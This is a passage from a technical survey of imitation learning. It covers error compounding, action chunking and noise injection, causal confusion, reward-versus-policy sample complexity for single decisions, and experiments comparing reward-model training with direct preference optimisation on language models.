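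where ε is the error of the policy search, 𝓡 is the class of rewards and m is the number of rounds. More practice reduces ε and more rounds reduce the last term, but Hε_Π remains. Since ε_Π can itself be as large as H, the loss grows linearly only if ε_Π stays bounded as runs get longer. The condition also ignores cliffs, from which no policy can recover.

The choice of restart states matters more when the learner can't copy the demonstrator. A robot that can't jump like a basketball player gains little from practising a dunk starting at the height of the rim, and should practise a layup instead. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore restart the learner from states it can reach, for example from weaker demonstrations by the same kind of robot. In one test, a barrier blocked the demonstrator's route through a maze, and theirs was the only interactive method that solved it. But the restart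 states came from the best policy available to the learner, so the method in effect needed a solution to the maze in advance. In other tests, they changed the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges. Cloning did consistently poorly, while restarting from states suited to the new body made inverse RL faster.

A team can often recognise misspecification from the training loss, which levels off no matter how many recordings the team adds but falls when the team tries a larger network. If the team has the resources to use the larger network, doing so repairs the problem with fewer resources than any kind of access would.

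### Small errors in continuous actions

The whole-run guarantee in Foster and colleagues' paper relies on exact matches, which a learner can't achieve with steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data doesn't solve this problem. Given n exact points on a smooth curve, a learner can predict the rest to within about 1/n, but it still misses the exact value practically everywhere. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible again but introduces rounding errors, which can also grow.

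Their simplest example shows how fast. Let x be the car's distance from its line and u the steering correction, with

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t$$

where ρ is slightly above 1 and ξ is either +1 or −1. If the driver never left the line, x was always zero and the recordings contain no information about ξ. Suppose the learner corrects in proportion to its distance, with u = kx. Each step then multiplies the error by k + ρ or by k − ρ, depending on ξ, and for any k at least one of these is as large as ρ in size. With ρ = 1.05, an error of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

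Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result for systems in which, unlike in the unstable car, errors die out by themselves. They construct two such systems, each with a demonstrator who keeps it stable, so that the demonstrators' recordings look the same. Any smooth policy that copies the recordings closely makes errors grow in at least one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the demonstrator. Over H steps, the learner's loss can be about 1.05^H times its error on demonstrated states, up to a cap. More recordings of the same kind reduce that error but not its growth. If the error falls as 1/n with n recordings, keeping the loss the same over 100 more steps requires about 131 times as many recordings.

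This result covers every method that learns only from recordings and returns a smooth policy, with or without random noise of a fixed kind. Such methods include inverse RL without further practice, and even offline RL with the true reward. If the system is unstable, errors can grow like 2^H for any kind of policy. These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such growth.

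In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of the stable system, the validation loss kept falling during training while the policy's performance in actual runs got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy. A team that chose its policy by validation loss alone would not have noticed either problem.

#### Acting in chunks and adding noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that need no practice by the learner. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions and carries them out before observing the state again. This works if the system is stable without feedback. As a rough example, suppose errors shrink by 10% per step on their own, but each new observation can double them. Observing at every step can then multiply the error by 1.8 each time,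 whereas observing every eight steps multiplies it by at most 0.86 per chunk.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them. Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate on a simulated tool-hanging task. Predicting a long chunk and carrying out only its first action didn't have the same effect. But simple chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't stable without feedback.

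For unstable systems, one remedy is to add noise while the demonstrator acts. With a racing driver, a motor would nudge the steering at random while the recording stored the action the driver intended. The recordings would then include the driver's corrections, which a perfect lap doesn't contain. About half the laps should have no nudges, because the noise shifts the car's average path and the learner also needs data from the normal one. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the driver can recover from small disturbances, then for a given error on the recordings, the learner's error when driving grows at most linearly with the length of the run.

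On HalfCheetah, noise worked about as well as DAgger, even though Zhang and colleagues collected all the data for it before training. On a simulated humanoid, noise was more reliable, because DAgger sometimes collected data from poor runs by the learner. With noise, the driver has to be available while the team records, but not afterwards. Old logs will work only if they happen to cover enough small deviations. Noise may be unsuitable for delicate work, such as handling small parts with robot fingers.

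Access to the environment can also repair cloning. If the dynamics are known, the learner can restrict its search to policies that keep the system stable, which keeps errors from exploding. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this search may take a lot of computation.

### Hidden information and misleading clues

A human driver can read a police officer's hand signals, which a self-driving car may not recognise. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat such differences as another form of misspecification, because no policy that uses only the car's inputs can do what the driver does.

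Suppose an officer at a junction waves the driver through half the time and otherwise signals to wait, and the driver always obeys. A cloned policy that can't see the signal minimises log loss by going at random half the time, so on a quarter of its visits it goes when the officer has signalled to wait. Recording more drives gives the same policy. Querying the driver doesn't help at this junction either, because the driver's answers depend on the signal the policy can't see.

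Practice with a reward that penalises collisions can at least teach the car a sensible substitute, such as waiting until the junction is clear. But the car will still be slower than the driver. If the signal never affects anything the car can observe, more recordings, questions or practice can't recover the lost time, and the car needs a better camera.

Querying the demonstrator is more useful when the learner lacks information and so gets into situations the demonstrator would have avoided. This happened in Gawas and colleagues' test, where the demonstrator was a program that had advance information about which patients would arrive.

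A learner can infer some hidden facts from past observations. For example, a driver can feel that the tyres are worn, and a learner could detect the wear from how far the car slid in the last few corners. A policy with memory might therefore learn to do this from recordings alone. However, memory also gives the policy access to its own past actions, which can mislead it.

A driver who chooses between left, right and straight on ten times a second might repeat the previous choice 95% of the time. A policy that always repeats the last action is then wrong on only 5% of decisions in held-out laps, but when it drives the track itself, it starts straight and never turns. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gave this kind of failure its usual name.

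This policy is wrong at every change of direction, so enough recordings will rule it out if everything the driver reacts to is visible and the class contains the driver's rule. Confusion that persists despite plenty of data therefore suggests that the class is too small or that some of the driver's reasons are hidden. Rohatgi and colleagues cite de Haan and colleagues' paper and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer and colleagues, 2021) among the work suggesting that misspecification may be why errors compound.

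The easiest repair is to remove past actions from the input, if the policy doesn't need them. If it does need them, being able to query the demonstrator is particularly useful. When the learner drives straight on in a left-hand bend, the demonstrator answers "left", so the previous action no longer predicts the correct one. Practice can also help, because a reward for staying on the track penalises the policy for running off it.

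The problem is harder when hidden noise affects both the recorded actions and what happens next. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives an example from airline pricing. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Economists handle this with an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing the action. Fuel costs might be one, since they raise ticket prices without changing how much people want to fly.

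The thesis reduces imitation with hidden noise to the same type of equations and derives a method that learns a policy with memory from recordings alone. The method's guarantee depends on assumptions about the noise and what the demonstrator could see. Ordinary recordings may not be enough to check them, so the team has to know something about how the data were produced.

### What known dynamics add when the policy is representable

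Suppose now that none of these problems occurs. There are finitely many states, the demonstrator is deterministic, and the learner can store a separate action for every state at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues' worst-case bounds for N demonstrated runs and |S| states are then, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{unknown dynamics: } \; \frac{|S|H^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{known dynamics: } \; \frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{N}$$

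With 10 states, 100 steps and 10,000 runs, the bounds are 10 points and 1 point out of a possible 100. Querying the demonstrator leaves the worst case at 10 points.

The larger bound comes from gaps in the recordings. At each step, the chance of reaching a state that the recordings don't cover at that step is about |S|/N. Over a run this adds up to |S|H/N, or 10% in the example. A learner that reaches such a state may lose up to H points, so the average loss is up to 10 points.

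Knowing the dynamics lets the learner use the recordings in two ways. It takes the demonstrator's actions from half of them and calculates exactly where those actions lead. For runs that leave the states covered by that half, it uses the other half to estimate how often the demonstrator visited each state, then chooses actions for the uncovered states so that its own runs visit each state about as often.

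The remaining error comes from estimating these frequencies. Ignoring constants, about |S|H = 1,000 of the 10,000 runs leave the covered states. That count varies randomly by about √1,000, or 32 runs, which is 0.3% of the 10,000. Multiplying by 100 points gives a loss of 0.3 points for a single fixed reward. Matching the frequencies of all the states at once adds a factor of about √|S|, which brings the loss to 1 point. The horizon's exponent falls from 2 to 3/2 because the learner now loses points only through the error in these frequencies, not on every run that leaves the covered states.

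This advantage depends on having a separate rule for every step. If the same rule applies at every step and there are three possible actions, log|Π| is only 11, and cloning's whole-run bound is 0.11 points without any knowledge of the dynamics. A learner also can't use a model of the dynamics to find out which line the driver prefers on the rare wet day.

Even a little knowledge of the dynamics can help a team learn more from its recordings. An *inverse dynamics model* predicts the action taken between two successive states. A team can train one on a few recordings with known actions, use it to label a large collection of videos, and then clone the result. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, argue that this model often takes fewer labelled examples to learn than the policy, because it tends to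 be simpler and less random. For the driver at the cone, two video frames show whether the car went left or right, even though nobody could have predicted it in advance. This helps when labelled data is scarce, but it can't make up for a policy class that is too small.

### Matching the repair to the failure

The same symptom can have several causes, so a team should try the free repairs before paying for access.

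| Failure | Visible symptom | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The policy class is too small | Training loss levels off, but falls with a larger network | A larger network; otherwise practice in the environment, or queries if the learner can represent the demonstrator's value function |
| Continuous actions in a system that is stable without feedback | Validation loss falls while actual runs get worse | Action chunks, with no extra access |
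| Continuous actions in an unstable system | The same, and action chunks make it worse | A demonstrator who records with added noise, queries during training, or known dynamics |
| The policy relies on its own past actions | Low held-out error, but the policy keeps repeating itself | Removing that input, or a demonstrator on call |
| Hidden facts that leave traces | Errors fall when the policy has memory | Recordings and memory, with extra assumptions if there is hidden noise |
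| Hidden facts that leave no trace | Errors persist with any network and any amount of data | No access restores the demonstrator's return; practice may find a safer substitute |
| A separate rule for every step | Losses grow faster than the length of the run | Sharing one rule across steps, known dynamics, or queries if mistakes are cheap to correct |
| A rare situation is missing from the recordings | Failures occur mainly in unfamiliar conditions | Recordings of that situation; queries help only once the learner reaches it |

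## Is a reward easier to learn than a policy? The case of a single decision

Yue and Le's tutorial assumes that a reward takes fewer demonstrations to learn than a policy. If so, a team that is short of recordings could get more out of the ones it has, without building a simulator or calling the driver back. The argument for the assumption goes like this:

1. A learner that searches N candidates, one of which is right, needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log N.
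2. There are fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies.
3. So a learner that searches rewards needs fewer demonstrations.

Ng and Russell assert a form of premise 2 when they describe the reward as the most succinct definition of a task. Premise 1 is a theorem for policies under the conditions in Foster and colleagues' paper. The counting argument behind it fails for rewards, so they need a new proof, which exists for tasks with a single decision. When both bounds have the form log N/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, they differ only in N, so the conclusion depends on premise 2.

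### An exam with many right answers

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a program that receives a question and returns one answer, with the supervised fine-tuning of language models in mind. A whole answer counts as one action, however long it is, so H = 1. Many answers may be correct. A contest problem, for instance, has an enormous number of complete proofs that differ in approach, wording or punctuation. The learner sees only one correct answer to each training question, and nobody grades its attempts.

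The reward function in this setting is like an examiner's marking scheme, which lists the answers that earn the mark for each question. The learner doesn't know the scheme, but it has a class 𝓡 of candidate schemes that includes the true one.

Suppose the exam has 1,000 possible questions and the learner has 1,000 candidate schemes, each of which accepts four answers to every question. The logarithm of the number of schemes is 6.9. A learner that clones needs a class of policies that contains the demonstrator's. Even if the demonstrator is always right and never varies, they could have settled on any of the four answers to each question, so there are up to 1,000 × 4^1,000 candidates:

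$$\log|\Pi| = \log 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 \log 4 \approx 6.9 + 1{,}386 = 1{,}393$$

If we ignore constants, reaching an error rate of 5% takes about 140 demonstrations (6.9/0.05) when learning a reward and about 28,000 (1,393/0.05) when learning a policy. The extra 1,386 in the policy's numerator comes from choices between right answers, which do not affect the mark.

### Turning one class into the other

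If the demonstrator is always right, someone who assumes a small policy class loses nothing by assuming a small reward class instead. Each policy in Π can be turned into a marking scheme that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give, which produces at most |Π| schemes. Because the demonstrator is always right, the true scheme accepts every answer accepted by the scheme built from the demonstrator's policy. A learner that scores 95% under the demonstrator's scheme therefore scores at least 95% under the true one.

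The conversion fails if the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose they answer a question correctly 90% of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 10%. The scheme written for this demonstrator accepts both answers, so a learner that always gives the wrong one gets full marks.

Even a single reward, here a marking scheme, allows infinitely many policies, because a demonstrator may choose among the right answers at random with any probabilities. Even if the demonstrator has to pick evenly from some subset of the four right answers, there are 15 subsets per question and 15^1,000 policies for each scheme.

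Joshi and colleagues consider the extreme case of a single scheme that accepts every answer. A learner can then get full marks without any demonstrations. But suppose the demonstrator has picked "yes" or "no" arbitrarily for each question, and there are twice as many equally common questions as demonstrations. At least half the questions are then missing from the data, and a learner that tries to copy the demonstrator can only guess at them. No number of demonstrations is enough for every exam, because an exam can always have twice as many questions.

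### Why the most probable policy can be a bad one

Cloning picks the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail no matter how much data there is, even when there are only two marking schemes and the demonstrator is always right.

In their first example, every question has the possible answers "yes" and "no". A strict scheme accepts only "no", a lenient one accepts both, and the examiner uses the strict one. Every demonstration is therefore a "no", which both schemes accept. Suppose the learner considers every policy that would always be right under at least one of the schemes, and picks one that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. That policy must answer "no" to the questions in the data, but its answers to other questions don't affect the likelihood. Because the lenient scheme allows "yes", the learner may pick a policy that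 answers "yes" to every new question. If all questions are equally common and there are 100 times as many questions as demonstrations, that policy scores at most 1% under the strict scheme.

This proof uses the worst of the many policies that fit the data equally well. A neural network trained only on "no" answers would almost certainly output "no" for new questions too. That would result from how networks generalise, since answering "no" to new questions doesn't make the training data any more likely.

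One could instead shrink the policy class to one policy per scheme, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that scheme accepts. The second example shows how this can fail. Scheme A accepts 100 answers to a single question and scheme B accepts 101, with only one answer in common. The examiner uses B, and the demonstrator always gives the common answer. A's policy gives that answer with probability 1/100 and B's with probability 1/101, so the data are more probable under A's policy, and increasingly so as more data arrive. But A's policy gives an answer that B accepts only 1% of the time.

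Here the class excludes the demonstrator's policy, because the demonstrator doesn't choose evenly among the right answers. Repeating the demonstrated answer would have earned full marks, and an ordinary network would learn to do that. Joshi and colleagues prove that with order log|𝓡|/ε demonstrations, the policy chosen from this small class still gives some right answer a probability of at least 1/κ on nearly all questions, where κ is the largest number of answers any scheme accepts. For essays, κ is astronomically large, so this guarantee is very weak.

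The two examples show that a small class of rewards doesn't guarantee that maximum likelihood will succeed, so anyone who wants to use premise 2 needs a different learner. They don't show that fine-tuning fails, because neither uses the kind of policy class that people fine-tune in practice.

### What a right answer fails to rule out

The counting argument for policies relied on every bad candidate eventually disagreeing with a demonstration. But an overly lenient marking scheme accepts every demonstration, so the demonstrations can't rule it out. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle with two candidate rules, "always answer 0" and "always answer 1". Seeing that 0 is right doesn't rule out "always answer 1", because 1 may also be right.

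A natural remedy is to take a vote. The learner discards every scheme that rejects a demonstration and then gives the answer that most of the remaining schemes accept. If each question had only one right answer, voting would work very well, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining schemes. When a question has several right answers, a mistake may eliminate hardly any.

Joshi and colleagues construct a class on which voting fails. One example has 1,000 schemes and 499 yes-or-no questions. The true scheme accepts only "yes". The other 999 accept "no" on every question, and they also accept "yes", except that each question has its own pair of schemes that reject it. On the first question, 999 schemes accept "no" and 998 accept "yes", so the learner answers "no" and is wrong. The demonstration, "yes", eliminates only the two schemes that rejected it. The same thing happens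 on every later question, so the learner gets all 499 wrong. For classes built this way, voting needs a number of demonstrations proportional to |𝓡| rather than to its logarithm.

### The learner that doubles weights

Joshi and colleagues' solution is a small change to the vote. Every scheme starts with a weight of 1, and for each demonstration the learner takes these steps:

1. Read the question and choose the answer for which the accepting schemes have the largest total weight.
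2. Look at the demonstrator's answer.
3. Set the weight of every scheme that rejects the demonstrator's answer to zero.
4. Double the weight of every remaining scheme that rejects the learner's own answer.

The last step makes sense even though the learner never finds out whether its answer was right. If the true scheme is one of those that reject the answer, the learner has made a mistake and should give more weight to that scheme next time.

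On the 499 questions, the learner's first answer is again "no". The two schemes that reject "yes" drop out, and the true scheme, the only one that rejects "no", rises to a weight of 2. On the second question, "yes" and "no" are tied at 997. If the learner picks "no", it makes its second mistake and the true scheme's weight rises to 4. On the third question, "yes" leads by 997 to 995. The learner answers "yes" and is right from then on, so it makes at most two mistakes, compared with 499 for the vote.

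The proof that this always works takes a few lines. Step 4 adds the weight of the schemes that accept the demonstrator's answer but reject the learner's. Step 3 removes at least the weight of the schemes that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstrator's. Because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, the amount added is never more than the amount removed. The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value, |𝓡|. The true scheme accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes,

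$$2^{M} \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$$

With 1,000 schemes, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions there are and whatever order they come in. This holds even if the demonstrator chooses among the right answers in order to mislead the learner.

To get a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the n demonstrations once, saving a copy of its weights before each one. For each new question, it picks one of the n copies at random and uses those weights to choose its answer. If the questions are independent draws from the same source, the chance of a wrong answer, averaged over possible sets of demonstrations, is at most 9/n. With 180 demonstrations, the average error is therefore at most 5%.

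Joshi and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ instead of on average. For an always-correct demonstrator, it is

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{n}$$

This settles premise 1 for rewards when there is one decision. The method resembles Syed and Schapire's game, which also shifts weight towards the rewards on which the learner does worse than the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues believe the older analysis carries over to single questions, but with an error of order √(log|𝓡|/n). The exam example would then need about 2,800 demonstrations instead of 140.

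### How large the saving really is

The figures of 140 and 28,000 come from upper bounds and leave out constants. With constants included and δ = 0.05, the guarantees require about 3,100 demonstrations when learning a reward and about 168,000 when learning a policy.

Learning 1,000 answers would not take 168,000 demonstrations, though. If all the questions are equally common, about 3,000 demonstrations cover 95% of them, so a program that memorises those answers and gets everything else wrong has an average error of 5%. The fair comparison for average error is therefore 180 demonstrations against 3,000, a factor of about 17.

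The saving is far larger when there are more questions. With a million equally common questions and the same 1,000 schemes, the program that memorises needs about three million demonstrations. The weight-doubling learner still needs 180, because its bound doesn't depend on the number of questions or the number of right answers. But this assumes that somebody can write down 1,000 schemes for a million questions and be sure one of them is exactly right.

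### A policy without a reward

In the example with the strict and the lenient scheme, the learner answers "no" to every new question, because both schemes accept that answer. It can't work out which scheme the examiner uses, however many correct demonstrations it sees. The theorem therefore shows that a policy is easy to learn if the reward belongs to a small class, not that the reward itself is easy to learn.

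Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish their method from inverse RL in the strict sense, which means recovering a reward that explains the demonstrations. They consider this harder than learning to answer well, and perhaps impossible from demonstrations alone. They group Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with their own method, since it uses each reward only to find where the current policy still differs from the demonstrator. They also cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem on the way to the one you care about. They use it to criticise cloning, which learns a whole distribution of answers when one right answer would do, but it applies equally well to recovering the reward first.

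### No environment, no questions to the demonstrator

The inverse RL methods in earlier sections needed access to the environment. In the exam, however, the answer to one question does not affect the next question, so the recorded questions are a fair sample of those the learner will face. The learner can test an answer by checking which schemes accept it, which takes computing time but no interaction with the environment.

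Writing an answer token by token doesn't change this, because the dynamics of text are known and deterministic. Joshi and colleagues extend the result to other tasks with deterministic dynamics by treating a complete sequence of actions as one large action. This extension doesn't cover tasks in which chance affects what follows an action.

### When the two classes are the same size

The saving depends on how many right answers there are. Keeping 1,000 questions and 1,000 schemes, the logarithms are:

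| Right answers per question | Rewards | Deterministic demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 700 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 1,393 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 4,612 |

In the top row, every scheme allows exactly one policy that is always right, so searching schemes and searching policies are the same task. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) confirms this by comparing a learner that sees one right answer with learners that also find out whether their own answer was right, or see the complete list of right answers. These learners generally have different mistake bounds, but the bounds are equal when each question has only one right answer, because the demonstration then gives the first learner all the information the others receive.

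The proof that the weight-doubling learner can't be improved by more than a constant factor also uses single-answer questions. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, construct exams on which any learner needs order log|𝓡|/ε demonstrations, even from a perfect demonstrator. Each question that matters has one right answer out of two, and many of these questions are so rare that they probably don't appear in the data. The policy class used for cloning is then the same size as the reward class, so the reward learner has no advantage over cloning on the exams that are hardest for it.

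Even with many right answers, a designer may know enough about the demonstrator to keep the policy class small. If the demonstrator always gives the shortest right answer, there is one policy per scheme and the logarithm is 6.9 again. If the demonstrator might have any of 20 such habits, the logarithm is 9.9. The large numbers in the table come from assuming nothing about how the demonstrator chooses. Assuming nothing is reasonable for a thousand anonymous annotators but too cautious for a program whose code the team can read.

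For neural networks, counting candidates doesn't automatically favour rewards. If a reward network has as many weights as the policy network, the two classes have the same size by this measure. A checker for a particular kind of problem may well be much smaller than a solver, but this has to be shown for each kind of problem. Joshi and colleagues leave open how a class of transformer rewards compares with a class of transformer policies.

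### When the style is part of the job

The argument depends on all correct answers being equally good, which isn't always the case. A publisher that wants new text in a particular author's voice would reject most factually correct answers. One can restrict the marking scheme to answers the author might have written, but the scheme then has to describe the author's habits, which makes the reward class as large as the policy class.

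According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models with reinforcement learning, copying mainly teaches format and phrasing. The search agent it describes needed supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because its outputs weren't well formed enough to grade. A fixed format is easy to include in a marking scheme, since one condition covers every question. Tone and phrasing are harder to write down, but examples convey them well.

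For question answering, Joshi and colleagues don't aim to match the demonstrators' distribution of answers. They would rather have the model say that people disagree about a question than reproduce the proportions in which some group answered it. That seems right for a medical assistant, but when a model simulates survey respondents, the user wants those proportions, and the reward learner wouldn't have to preserve them.

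### Demonstrators who make mistakes

One wrong demonstration is enough to break the learner as described so far, because step 3 would delete the true scheme for good. Joshi and colleagues therefore use a gentler update. A scheme that rejects the demonstrator's answer has its weight multiplied by 1 − γ, and a scheme that rejects the learner's answer has its weight multiplied by 1 + γ. The designer sets γ between 0 and 1/2, lower for a worse demonstrator. The aim is also more modest, since the learner now tries to match the demonstrator's score instead of getting everything right. If Δ is the demonstrator's shortfall from a perfect score, the error is of order

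$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}$$

In the exam example, suppose the demonstrator gets 10% of the questions wrong and the learner should come within one percentage point of that score. The first term then requires about 6,900 demonstrations and the second about 690. Cloning needs more demonstrations in the same way, with log|Π| in place of log|𝓡|. A smaller class therefore still reduces the number needed, but the conversion from policies to schemes no longer works, so a small policy class doesn't guarantee a small reward class.

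Chakraborty and Ma show that the slowdown is unavoidable for a learner that gives one answer. Their example has one question and two possible answers, only one of which is right. The learner has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. If the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, about 65 demonstrations are enough for the learner to choose correctly 95% of the time. If the demonstrator is right only 52% of the time, it takes about 1,700.

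A learner that may give two answers can return both a and b and is certain to have the right one. Chakraborty and Ma prove more generally that if a learner may give two or more answers per question and only the best counts, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², however bad the demonstrator is. Extra answers also help when the demonstrator is perfect. Joshi and colleagues show that a learner with k answers makes at most log|𝓡|/log(k + 1) mistakes, so with 1,000 schemes the limit falls from nine mistakes with one answer to three with nine answers. Extra answers are useful only if someone can pick out the best one. This is easy for programs with a test suite, but two contradictory diagnoses are little help to a patient who can't tell which is right.

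### If none of the schemes is right

The results also depend on the true scheme being in the class, and a learner can fail badly when it isn't. Pour and colleagues give an example with two schemes, one of which accepts only answer 1 and the other only answer 2. One of these answers is in fact right in every round. A number between 3 and 100, which changes from round to round, is also right, and the demonstrator always gives that number. The demonstrations therefore don't show whether 1 or 2 is right, and a learner choosing between them has to guess, even though one of the two schemes would have given it a right answer every time.

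Pour and colleagues also use a stricter measure, to address the objection that both schemes are incomplete and neither should be the standard. This measure counts a scheme as wrong whenever its list of right answers differs from the true list. Even then, the learner's excess mistakes over the best scheme can grow in proportion to the number of questions, with only three schemes in the class. Shao and colleagues find the same kind of growth in their setting with only two candidates.

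The gentler update doesn't solve this problem. Its guarantee holds for every scheme in the class, which is reassuring if one of them is true. If none is, the scheme that agrees best with the demonstrations may be one that accepts almost anything, and Pour and colleagues object that scoring well under such a scheme means little. Cloning also has trouble when the class is wrong, but its team can at least see the training loss level off, whereas a lenient scheme agrees with all the data and so gives no such warning.

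### The cost of keeping every candidate

The learner also has to store a weight for every scheme and search all possible answers for the one with the most support. This is easy for 1,000 schemes, but a reward network with only ten 32-bit parameters has 2^320 possible settings, too many to store a weight for each. Pour and colleagues extend the mistake bounds to infinite classes by replacing the logarithm with another measure of complexity, but this doesn't solve the computational problem. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could run in practice, but leave open which class of rewards such a version should use for a language model and whether it would do better than cloning.

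## Tests on language models: does a separate reward model get more from the same data?

When a robot trained with a learned reward beats a cloned one, it is hard to tell why, because the first robot also practised in its environment and learned things about the dynamics that the cloned one did not. Text generation avoids this problem. Each action just appends a token, so practice teaches a language model nothing about the dynamics. The model can also restart from any half-written answer, which takes some computing time. If a language model trained with a reward model still does better than a cloned one, the reason must be the reward or how training uses the data.

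Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ran a careful test of this kind in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They used preference data rather than demonstrations. Each item is a pair of summaries of the same forum post, with the better one labelled.

### Two routes to the same policy

The usual model of such labels, named after Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻:

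$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of two points means that people choose y⁺ 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), designers first fit a reward model that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then use RL to train a policy that scores well under it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and puts the policy's own log-probability in its place:

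$$r_\pi(y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t. In practice, DPO also subtracts the log-probability under the starting model, so that the policy doesn't drift too far from it.

Training a separate reward model, as RLHF does, seems pointless. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing a dataset cannot add information about whatever produced it. The reward model may lose some of the information in the human choices, and the policy's new summaries don't recover it, because the reward model scores them and no person does. On-policy distillation differs because a larger model supplies new judgements of the learner's text.

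Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes end at the same policy if the candidate rewards are exactly the log-probabilities of the candidate policies and every optimisation succeeds. Both routes then maximise the same quantity over the same set, so the fitted reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct training finds. The RL stage maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. Its solution gives each answer a probability proportional to e^{r(y)}, which is π̂ when r = log π̂. For example, if the data support a reward two points higher for one summary than for another, both routes make the first summary e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second. A similar result holds with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, provided that the candidates include the best of all possible policies.

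### The measured gap

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 117,000 written summaries, then trained it on about 93,000 preference pairs. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. It differed in structure only in its final layer, which returned one number for a whole summary instead of probabilities for the next token.

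They also used DPO as the optimiser on both routes. On the reward-model route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. The other training settings stayed the same.

The reward-model route did better than direct training, although the theorem predicts a tie. When GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 held-out posts, the reward-model route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when both routes had only a fraction of the preference data. The reward model also improved a policy that had already finished direct training on the same pairs. That policy improved on the mathematical objective that both routes are designed to optimise as well, so the gain was not just a result of how GPT-4o judges summaries.

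### Rival explanations

One popular explanation is that a model learns more from feedback on its own text than from feedback on text from other sources. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO improved considerably when the model periodically wrote new answers for comparison. But Swamy and colleagues point out that the labels on the new summaries are only predictions from a model trained on the old ones. In principle, a planner could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling any text, so the samples aren't necessary, though they may still help a real optimiser.

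Another theory is that the gap arises because DPO fails to keep the policy close to its starting model. But in earlier studies, adding an explicit penalty for drifting from that model did not completely close the gap. Both routes in the summarisation test also used the same form of penalty.

Perhaps the extra samples make the optimisation easier, even if the original data already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by having the reward model label summaries of many more posts. This nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate.

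One experiment counts against another possible explanation, that a reward model makes better use of varied data. The original pairs came from many different models, so the researchers made a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the better one in each pair. A reward model trained on these pairs still improved a policy that had finished direct training.

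The other half of that experiment is harder to reconcile with their own account. Starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint, training with a reward model only matched direct training, whereas on the original data it had done clearly better. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was only relabelling the same model's summaries. But the result suggests that part of the original gap came from training directly on other models' text, and that the source of the samples does matter.

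The last rival explanation is that separate reward models work better on unfamiliar text. The researchers tested this by scoring many summaries, keeping the highest-scoring one and measuring its quality. Separate reward models picked better summaries than policies used as reward models. They were also more accurate on held-out pairs like those in the training data, and the two measures were perfectly correlated when there were many summaries to choose from. So the advantage already exists on familiar data, and generalisation to unfamiliar text can't be its root cause.

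### Judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues explain this by a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging a result takes a simpler function than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model can learn from a few comparisons that reaching the exit without crossing a wall beats everything else, but a policy has to know the right direction in every cell.

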